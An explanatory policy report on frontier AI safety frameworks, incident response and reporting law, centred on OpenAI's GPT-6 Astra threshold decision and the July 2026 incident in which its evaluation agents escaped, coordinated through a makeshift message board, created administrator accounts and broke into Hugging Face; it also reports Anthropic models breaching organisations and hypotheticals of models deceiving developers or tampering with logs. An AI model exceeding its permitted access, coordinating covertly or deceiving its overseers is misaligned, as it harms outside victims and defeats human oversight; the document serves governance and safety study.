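OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 shows what compliance can look like. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI wrote it in response to SB 53 and also cited the EU Code, which the company had signed the year before. The framework covers cyber offence, risk management and incident response, among other subjects. OpenAI expects to keep revising it in light of national and international standards on AI risk management.

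Using one document for both regimes makes sense, since a description of how OpenAI tests for cyber offence is useful to regulators in both California and the EU. But breaking a promise in its SB 53 framework would itself violate the California law, while in the EU the same lapse would count as evidence on whether OpenAI had met its duties under the AI Act. The EU Code also requires an assessment of harmful manipulation, which is not on SB 53's list of catastrophic risks.

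OpenAI also has an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. The company relied on this document when a model came close to the framework's most serious cyber threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity at launch for the first time. It did so as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Six months later it was considering whether GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

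Under the 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework, a model would have Critical cyber capability if, without human help, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a high-level goal. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which the framework already set out for High capability but not yet for Critical.

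| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the 2025 framework had fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet strengthened controls | The threshold and a halt, but not the details of the controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold | No two-week period |
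| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | The need for adequate safeguards, but no detailed test of adequacy |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and restricted its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers | The category, but not who should have access |
| 3 September | Began to release a version that refuses advanced cyber requests | No such two-tier release |

The dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and from reports by Reuters and Axios. The threshold does not explain every pause, because OpenAI was also tightening its controls after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face in July.

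The framework clearly had some effect. OpenAI had named the danger before it built the model, and it acted before it was certain that the model had the dangerous capability. Waiting for proof would have been a poor policy, because the tests needed to prove such a capability are difficult and perhaps dangerous. The EU Code similarly requires a developer to act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

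However, OpenAI had to make most of the difficult decisions in August. It had to decide which work was safe enough to continue, what would justify a restart, and which outsiders could use the full model. The 2025 text called for a halt to "further development", while OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. Whether that satisfied the older wording depends on when OpenAI settled its safeguards for the Critical level. Outsiders could have checked this more easily if the framework had listed those safeguards earlier.

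The release also shows that a model can reach the highest threshold and still go on the market. OpenAI released Astra more widely within days of the designation, judging that restricting the model's cyber features made this safe enough. That may well be right, but safety then depends far more on the quality of the refusals and filters than on the label.

### From a test score to a risk

A capability threshold specifies what a model can do without measuring how likely people are to get hurt or how badly. In the Oxford memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) examined this gap by comparing the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. Marta Ziosi, the lead author, was a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the EU Code.

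The comparison found that the companies tend to leave their definition of risk implicit. OpenAI is an exception, since it refers to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline. The choice of baseline can change the assessment. If a competitor has already released a model that helps criminals write malicious software, a second such model may add little marginal risk, even though the total danger remains high. A company that measures only marginal risk could therefore find each new release acceptable while the total danger grows.

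The memo also found that companies rarely explained why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic was among the most explicit, because it modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. But an analogy with laboratories does not show that a particular level is right for software. It was also unclear whether a company's same-numbered tiers for different dangers represent equal risk. A level-4 threshold for weapons might imply far more or far less harm than a level-4 threshold for automated AI research.

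Most frontier thresholds describe a dangerous scenario in words, while aviation uses a more explicit numerical limit. According to the memo, the industry allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can estimate failure rates for an aircraft's parts and check whether the total stays within the limit.

A simple calculation shows what is missing between a test score and a risk. Take the model that broke into 12 of 20 test networks, and suppose that:

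- 1,000 criminals a year tell it to attack a real network and leave it to work alone.
- The developer's filter fails to stop 5% of them.
- Real networks are harder than the test, so only 10% of the remaining attacks succeed.
- One successful attack in 500 causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The model would then cause 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5 break-ins a year, and the expected number of billion-dollar disasters would be 5 ÷ 500 = 0.01 a year, or about one a century. If the filter missed half of the criminals instead of 5%, that would rise to one a decade, but the model's test score would still be 12 out of 20.

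These figures are invented, and nobody has good values for most of them, which is probably the best argument for capability thresholds. A developer can measure whether a model breaks into a test network, but an estimate of disasters per century could rest almost entirely on guesses, however precise it looks. Writing out the guesses would still help, because a regulator could then see which ones matter most. In this example, a better test of the filter would be more useful than another twenty simulated networks.

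Results from Astra raise the same difficulty. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase is worrying, but the 29.2% rate may not carry over to real tasks, because the classifiers were off and the environment was simulated. The result reflects what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. The EU Code lets developers include such tendencies in their tiers but does not require it.

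Ziosi and colleagues credit the frameworks with features that general standards rarely have, such as stress tests by outside experts and early indicators that trigger deeper testing. Meta's framework tied its risk levels to specific decisions, including stopping development. The memo covers only published documents, and the companies may have reasoned more carefully in private.

The European Code appears to require developers to link test results to a risk estimate, because signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. But the estimate can be qualitative, and the Code gives "moderate" as an example of a risk score. A developer could test a model thoroughly, rate the risk "moderate", and still leave the reader unsure how the test results led to that score.

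*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues, identifies unresolved problems in setting risk criteria and in deciding whether to accept a risk. Its categories of problems include a lack of scientific consensus, poor implementation, and frontier practices that conflict with established risk management or may even undermine it. Capability thresholds could fit the last category if a company uses them instead of estimating risk. The paper proposes no specific solutions, but companies can already address part of the problem by explaining their limits. Even a developer that cannot calculate the probability of a disaster can explain why it set its limit at 12 networks and not 6.

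### The objection that developers can rewrite their own frameworks

A threshold may offer little protection if the company can change it when it becomes inconvenient. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

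Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose influence over research and policy. Anthropic also thought that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had hoped, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy relies more on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for safety work, and on Risk Reports, which assess the company's models.

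The argument about competitors is serious, because a pause does little good if another company releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But every developer can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will pause. The old pledge was valuable because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company. A promise to pause only when comfortably ahead is much weaker, because a company in a close race will rarely be in that position.

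Some revision is still necessary, because a threshold set in 2024 may have measured the wrong thing. The EU Code and both state laws therefore require regular reviews. The main question is whether anyone outside the company can object when a revision weakens protection.

California's SB 53 largely leaves a large developer free to change its safety framework. The developer must publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need permission, and faster progress by competitors would count as a reason. New York's rule is the same. The duty to justify changes applies to the framework required by law, so it might not cover a promise that a company makes only in a voluntary policy. Anthropic, for example, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The ban on misleading statements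 about catastrophic risk still covers both.

The EU Code makes it harder for a developer to weaken its framework. A signatory must give the AI Office the full, unredacted framework and explain each change. The framework must remain at least state of the art, with no general exception for a developer that has fallen behind its competitors. The company may not proceed if a risk is unacceptable, but it proposes its own definition of "acceptable". The Code also defines "best practice" as what providers of such models accept, so part of the benchmark would become weaker if they all relaxed their frameworks together.

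The state laws may also encourage developers to write vague frameworks. A developer can face penalties for breaking its own framework, and a prosecutor can more easily check a commitment to stop at 12 networks out of 20 than a promise of "appropriate safeguards", so the precise commitment carries more legal risk. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" could counter this if the state is willing to reject frameworks that are too vague to enforce.

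## How a developer prepares for, contains and recovers from an incident

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it responds to critical safety incidents, but does not specify what a good response involves. Security teams have worked on that question for decades, mostly in response to hacking and data theft, and AI developers can borrow much of what they learned. This may be one reason NIST's 2024 standards plan, NIST AI 100-5, rated incident response as ready to standardise.

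The main international text, ISO/IEC 27035, divides incident management into five phases: plan and prepare, detect and report, assess and decide, respond, and learn lessons. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) rewrote NIST's handbook, SP 800-61, as *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They dropped most of its step-by-step instructions because the details now change too often to maintain in one document. A developer that adopts the handbook must therefore write its own playbooks, which list the steps staff should take in a particular kind of incident.

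The handbook defines an incident broadly enough to cover some AI failures. The definition includes events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and actual or imminent violations of a security policy. If the policy forbids agents from leaving their test environment, an escape is an incident even if it harms nobody. But a model that gives a user a workable recipe for a pathogen may not violate any security policy, so an AI developer needs some incident categories that a bank or hospital does not.

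### Who may stop a model

An incident response policy should specify which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may keep this authority for drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service. That makes sense for a payment system that millions of people use, but less so for an internal test at three in the morning, when an hour's delay to find an executive could do more damage than stopping the test unnecessarily.

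O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted security practice to frontier models that customers already use. They left it to each company to divide up the authority, but set out what it should consider:

- **Automation.** Some harm is irreversible by the time a person has read the alert, for example when a model has already sent someone the design of a new pathogen or a thief has copied the weights. A developer may want software to block these events without asking anyone.
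- **Shared authority.** Toyota let any worker on its production line pull a cord to pause production. Amazon gave its customer-support agents a similar power to withdraw a defective product from sale.
- **Commitment.** A plan is worth little if managers can ignore it when it becomes expensive. Automatic triggers, public commitments and legal penalties all make this harder.

A developer could sensibly let any on-call engineer stop an evaluation but require senior approval to restart it, because an unnecessary stop only wastes some computing time, while continuing when it should have stopped may hurt people outside the company. Shutting down a model that an ambulance service relies on, however, could itself lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with such customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

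### Which signals raise an alarm

A developer can look for signs of an incident in network traffic, login attempts, a model's text inputs and outputs, repeated capability tests and user complaints. Nelson and colleagues also want outsiders to have a way to report that one of the organisation's systems is attacking them. Such a report used to suggest that a hacker had taken over a company's server, but at a frontier developer it could also mean that the developer's own model is carrying out the attack.

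Automated monitors may miss many incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Monitors for the generative AI services also raised more false alarms, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

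This gap is partly due to how new the services were. Almost half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of software. Chen and colleagues also found less variety in the AI services' monitors, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 elsewhere. The AI incidents took about 72% longer to resolve on average, partly because one symptom could have several causes. An odd answer might come from a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a bug or a confused customer.

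These incidents were mostly outages, slow responses and failed deployments, so the rate at which monitors miss a dangerous agent could be higher or lower than 38.3%. People may also be less likely to notice a dangerous agent than an outage, because customers can see a garbled answer on their screens but not an agent probing a laboratory's network overnight.

More sensitive alarms would help only up to a point. One of Microsoft's monitors raised an alert when more than 4% of a service's requests failed within an hour. A 1% limit would have caught smaller faults, but it would also have sent engineers after more false alarms and delayed their work on real ones. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) expect this balance to become harder to strike as AI systems and their monitors grow. They also note that other high-risk industries systematically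 collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

### Why detection time matters so much

A simple formula shows what a late alarm costs:

harmful actions = rate × (time to detect + time to contain)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent takes 10 harmful actions an hour, its developer notices after 72 hours, and staff need another 6 hours to stop it. The agent would take 10 × (72 + 6) = 780 harmful actions. If the developer noticed after 12 hours, the total would be 10 × (12 + 6) = 180. If the developer noticed after 72 hours but stopped the agent instantly, the total would be 10 × 72 = 720. In this example, better monitoring prevents far more harmful actions than a faster shutdown.

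The formula assumes a constant rate, but the rate would probably rise if agents shared passwords and methods. If it started at 10 harmful actions an hour and doubled every day, the total would reach about 240 after 18 hours and about 2,950 after 78 hours. Early detection would then cut the harm by a factor of about 12, compared with about 4 at a constant rate. The formula also counts every action equally, although one stolen master password could matter more than a thousand failed logins.

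### How severe is it?

Somebody has to classify each alert. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish real incidents, false alarms and "benign positives", in which the monitor correctly detects activity the company has approved, such as a planned security test. Benign positives are a particular problem for frontier developers because, when a company has told a model to practise hacking, staff may take an alert about hacking as proof that the test is working.

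Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in the order in which they arrive. They suggest ranking them by factors such as the importance of the affected systems, the data at risk, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover. A developer can turn such factors into levels that an engineer can apply quickly. The scale below is invented:

| Level | Example | Who decides | Immediate action |
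|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent tries a blocked web address once | The evaluation team | Log it and review it within a week |
| 2 | An agent keeps probing the limits of its environment, or leaves messages for other agents | The on-call engineer | Pause the run and save its records |
| 3 | An agent reaches the internet without permission or obtains an administrator's password | The incident lead | Stop every run of that model and cut its network access |
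| 4 | An agent enters another organisation's systems, or someone copies the weights | The incident lead, who informs executives at once | Shut the model down and warn the victim |

An engineer can act at level 2 of this scale without proving that anyone was harmed. If the scale had been based only on damage, the run would have continued until an agent hurt someone.

### What to keep and whom to tell

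Containment can destroy evidence. Wiping and rebuilding a compromised machine is often the safest response, but it erases the traces an investigator needs. The plan should therefore specify what staff copy first and who can access the copies. Nelson and colleagues recommend recording what responders do as well as what the attacker did, and protecting the records from alteration.

For an AI agent, the useful technical records include its instructions and permissions, any changes to them, and the actions it took. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as who approved the safeguards and how staff escalated their concerns. Without the organisational records, an investigator might be able to explain how an agent got a password but not why nobody stopped it. The developer should also save the exact version of the model, even if the model is dangerous, because deleting it makes the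 behaviour much harder to reproduce and study.

The plan should list whom to contact, in what order, and who speaks for the company. Customers and suppliers will be on most lists already, and the law may require notice to an authority. AI developers also have to prepare for a victim that is neither a customer nor a supplier, because an AI agent with internet access could break into almost any organisation. The developer may need to find the right person at a firm it has never dealt with, outside working hours, and persuade them that the warning is real.

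### Graded corrections for a deployed model

Once customers are using a model, the developer can restrict it without shutting it down completely. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a set of "deployment corrections" in 2023. For example, if someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer might limit the model to approved safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous model until engineers had fixed the problem.

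These corrections rely on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore excluded open-source models, for which they called the restrictions "largely unenforceable". The last two columns of the table extend the analysis to stolen weights and models used only in-house.

| Correction | What the developer does | If the weights are public | If a thief has the weights | If the model is only in-house |
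|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks abusers, or admits only an approved list | Anyone can run a copy | The thief needs no account | The users are the company's own staff and agents, so there may be nobody to block |
| Limits on frequency | Caps prompts per hour, or an agent's calls to other software | Each user sets the pace | The thief sets the pace | Works if the cap also covers automated tests |
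| Limits on capabilities | Filters outputs, restricts autonomy or retrains the model | Users can remove filters and retrain their copies | The thief can do the same | Works, but testers may have switched safeguards off on purpose |
| Limits on uses | Bans high-stakes uses or removes access to tools | A licence can forbid a use, but the developer may never learn of a breach | The thief ignores the terms | Works if network controls enforce the rule |
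| Withdrawal | Takes the model off the market, cuts the power or deletes it | Existing copies survive | The stolen copy survives | Works if the company can find every running copy |

A developer that publishes its weights can still release a safer version or warn users, but it cannot recall the copies they have downloaded. It therefore has to do most of its risk management before release. A company that keeps its weights private similarly cannot recall them once they are stolen, which is a good argument for automatically blocking large unexplained transfers of data.

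Stolen weights can also undermine another company's safeguards. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, someone leaks the weights of one developer's model, and users of that model find ways around the filters of a second developer, whose own weights have not leaked. The second developer considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but decides that attackers could break into their accounts too, so it withdraws the model altogether.

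A developer has full technical control over a model it uses only in-house, but it has no customers to notice that something is wrong. The people who must decide whether to stop the model may also need it for their own work.

Commercial pressure makes a model harder to withdraw over time. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, too soon for many businesses to have come to depend on either. Withdrawal would be much more costly for a company whose model runs inside thousands of other products. Milder corrections give that company an alternative, but they also give it an excuse to try a less costly restriction first when only withdrawal would be enough.

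### Recovery and the decision to restart

To recover, a developer must first choose what to restore, and the fastest option is usually a rollback to an earlier version. In the Microsoft study, engineers used rollbacks for 15.2% of serious AI incidents. They repaired code in only 7.6%, although bugs had caused 21.5%, because under time pressure they restored service by other means and left the repair for later. Rolling back before fixing the cause is sensible for an outage, but riskier for a dangerous model, because the earlier version may have the same weakness.

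Retraining takes longer and may not remove the weakness either. O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to make models refuse dangerous requests, steers a model away from harmful outputs without removing the underlying capability. A new prompt might bring the harmful outputs back. After retraining, the developer should at least test the model on the situation that led to the incident and on variations that the training did not cover.

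Nelson and colleagues recommend that staff examine backups for signs of tampering, remove the root causes of the incident and verify that the restoration worked before putting a repaired system back into use. Staff should keep monitoring the system afterwards. The organisation then declares the recovery over when it has met its own criteria, and writes a report on what happened, what responders did and what they learned.

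Before restarting a frontier model after an incident, a developer could require it to complete 1,000 repeat test runs without an escape. Even if the model passes, its true escape rate could be as high as about 0.3% per run, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 50,000 runs would produce about 150 escapes. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which they would not be if agents could pass each other tips. A clean test is useful evidence, but the developer still needs barriers that work when an agent tries to escape.

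A restart also needs approval, preferably from someone with no launch date to meet, but frontier developers mostly approve their own. O'Brien and colleagues describe how drug trials handle restarts. When AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused trials during the Covid-19 pandemic because participants had fallen ill, independent safety boards were responsible for investigating and recommending whether to resume. Regulators could accept the recommendation or ask for more information. This could be slow, as when AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

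The root-cause review should cover decisions as well as software. Besides identifying any flaw the agent exploited, it should explain why the agent was looking for a way out, why an alert did not lead to a stop, and why the company restarted too soon. All three questions came up in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The later pause and restart are the ones described earlier in connection with GPT-6 Astra.

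| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitor detects suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an internal service fails, responders find that agents have taken control of it. They take it offline, save its storage and revoke the agents' passwords. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations. |
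| 8 July | Agents get back onto the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts wider containment. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
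| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved and locks away their weights. |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning meant for deployment. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research organisations publish their reviews. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run. |

The monitor raised an alert on 27 June, and the responders discovered that the agents were using an internal software service as an improvised message board. The responders seem to have treated the activity as a benign positive. That was understandable, since the evaluation was supposed to involve hacking, but the agents were now hacking something outside the exercise. On the invented scale above, this would have been at least level 2, and the engineer would have paused the run. In ISO/IEC 27035 terms, detection succeeded, but the response went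 wrong at the "assess and decide" phase.

The recovery of 5 to 7 July failed for a related reason. OpenAI repaired the service but did not deal with the agents' tendency to attack it. It removed the shared password, blocked the flaws it knew about, reported a vulnerability to the software's maker and restarted the evaluations. Within a day the agents had found another way out. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet grasp that the agents were communicating or why this mattered, although responders had seen the message board more than a week earlier. A rule requiring OpenAI to establish why the agents had attacked the service, as well as confirm that the hole was closed, before restarting might have delayed the evaluations long enough for someone to connect the message board with the attacks.

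#### From the attack to attribution

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. So Hugging Face's own response limited the damage there, well before OpenAI knew it had a problem.

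On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact a day earlier.) On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face passwords among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. They called Hugging Face to have the passwords cancelled and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face's records also contained OpenAI's server name and the same outside account. The two companies could establish that they had been investigating the same attack only because both had kept their evidence.

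The ten days in the headline are the gap between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. If so, most of the delay came from slow detection, and a stricter deadline for notifying victims would have made little difference.

The timestamps in OpenAI's report support this. Agents regained internet access shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, and the decisive alert came about 276 hours later, around noon on 19 July. Responders began to stop the evaluation five and a half hours after the alert. Halving the detection time would have saved more than five days, compared with less than three hours from halving the response time.

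#### Containment

Once OpenAI understood the situation, it responded on 20 July by blocking the evaluation from running, closing 311 message stores, removing 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and initially denying its research workloads all outbound network access. It then rebuilt the compromised systems.

Finding every copy of the models took longer. OpenAI reported that all workloads of the research model family were shut down by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July, nine days after identifying its agents as the likely attackers. A developer can fully shut down a model only if it knows everywhere the model is running. OpenAI is now building tools to halt evaluations by type of task or agent across the whole company.

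An incident response plan should allow for corrections to public statements, as Hugging Face's experience shows. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that the company's first notice, on 16 July, described access to limited internal data while it was still assessing the effects on customers. The company published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, later edits corrected how long the attack had lasted, and on 30 July it corrected what it had said about the role of third parties. If a company waits until it is certain, its warning will come too late, so it needs to publish early and then correct any errors that would mislead people.

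#### What OpenAI changed

On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody thought it had to be stopped. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end an experiment. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

The rule depends on what counts as a false positive. The responders in June had correctly identified real activity by agents, so the alert was not false in the ordinary sense. But an engineer who thinks "this is just the evaluation" might still close it as one. OpenAI also plans triggers for specific behaviours, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, which would make alerts harder to dismiss for that reason.

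OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment itself after studying the incident closely, and a known pattern is easier to catch than an unfamiliar one. The earlier alerts also show that paging the security team does not guarantee that the activity will be stopped.

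OpenAI says it re-enables models one workload at a time, subject to monitoring, review, and limits on their environment and network access. The lower-risk cyber evaluations did not automatically get clearance to resume. Decision rights were still unsettled on 26 August, when OpenAI's report listed approval of restoration among the decisions that a new protocol "will" clarify. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run two days later. Its internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board review the repairs, so the company had some separation between those who run the experiments and those who oversee them.

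#### The outside reviews

OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report in its disclosure of 21 July. In an update eight days later, it named three outside reviewers: the security company CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on the same day that OpenAI published its own 37-page report.

OpenAI asked them to analyse only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack and much of what the agents did to coordinate it, but not the decision of 27 June to let the evaluation run, the repairs of 5 and 6 July, or any of the response from 19 July onwards. CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, but the public account of how well OpenAI's staff responded comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI was fairly candid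 in disclosing the missed alert and conceding that early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Still, a review of incident response should cover everything from the first warning through the restart.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The earliest incident was in April. A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

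In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had responded by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it stopped the kinds of work that seemed most dangerous rather than all research.

The two causes may call for different checks before restarting. A developer can check for a misconfigured evaluation directly, by testing before each run that an agent cannot reach real systems. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about, so a checklist of settings would not have been enough, and the company also needed monitors and independent barriers. It is hard to judge either pause by its length alone, because two weeks could be ample for correcting a network setting but far too short for changing how a model behaves.

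## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and by when

A developer may have to report an incident to a public authority, sometimes before containing it. Whether it must report depends largely on how the law defines a reportable incident. The EU Code of Practice calls for a report when someone steals a copy of a model's weights, even if nobody gets hurt, but California's SB 53 does not. California may require a report if a model deceives its developer without causing harm, while the EU usually would not. The rules also differ on the deadline, which office receives the report, what it must contain and who may read it.

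### What counts as a reportable incident

The EU AI Act's term is "serious incident". As Sidhu and colleagues set out in their comparison of definitions, an incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
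- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. If hospital software ranks a patient too low in the queue and the patient dies waiting, the software has indirectly led to a death. The word "irreversible" narrows the definition, since an AI system that cuts a city's power for six hours has probably caused a reversible disruption, although any resulting deaths would count separately. The European Commission's draft guidance helps clarify some of the vaguer words. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* reports that, for environmental harm, companies should consider the site's earlier condition and how lasting, extensive and reversible the damage is.

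The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has a similar but looser definition of an "AI incident". It covers harm from developing or using an AI system as well as from a malfunction. The harm need not be serious, and a disruption of infrastructure need not be irreversible. The definition also includes harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. It is not binding, but public databases of AI incidents and proposals for new laws build on it.

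SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event. In the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, they are:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk, meaning one above the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
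3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes a death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York's RAISE Act now has the same four categories. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version tied reportable incidents to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

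| Definition | Does it require actual harm? | Does it reach near misses? | Does it reach deception by a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, although a breach of fundamental rights may injure nobody physically | No | Only if the deception leads to a listed harm |
| EU Code | Mostly, but a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | Only as background to a report on a serious incident | Only if it leads to a listed harm or breach |
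| SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | Only through the deception category | Yes, under the conditions above |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| OECD | Yes | No; the OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard" | Only if it leads to harm |

The deception category is therefore the only part of the American definitions that could give a state early warning, and its conditions are strict. If a model doing routine programming for its developer edited a log to hide that it had copied an administrator's password, that could well qualify. It would not qualify if the developer had set up the task to test whether the model would tamper with logs. A model that lies about a failed software test to seem more competent has deceived its developer, but probably hasn't increased the risk of a catastrophe. Neither state defines "deceptive techniques" or "materially increased", so the developer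 makes the initial judgment, and usually nobody outside the company knows about the event.

It is also somewhat unclear whether the EU Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach that has not yet caused other harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers five days to report such breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A developer could therefore argue that stolen weights need no report until they lead to one of the four harms the Act lists. The broader reading seems better, because the Code names the breach itself as something to report and requires its measures to be interpreted in light of their purpose. CSIS also counts a serious cybersecurity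 breach as a serious incident.

### The deadlines and what starts them

The EU has separate deadlines for high-risk systems, under Article 73 of the AI Act, and for general-purpose models with systemic risk, under the Code. The table draws on the Code's text, the state laws and two law firms' accounts of Article 73: Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*.

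| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts the deadline | Follow-up reports | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | The provider, or in some cases the company using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident | The first report may be incomplete, with the rest to follow | Probably little effect before 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
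| EU Code | 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
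| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers the incident or, for the shorter deadline, the imminent risk | None required, but the developer may amend its report | 1 January 2026 |
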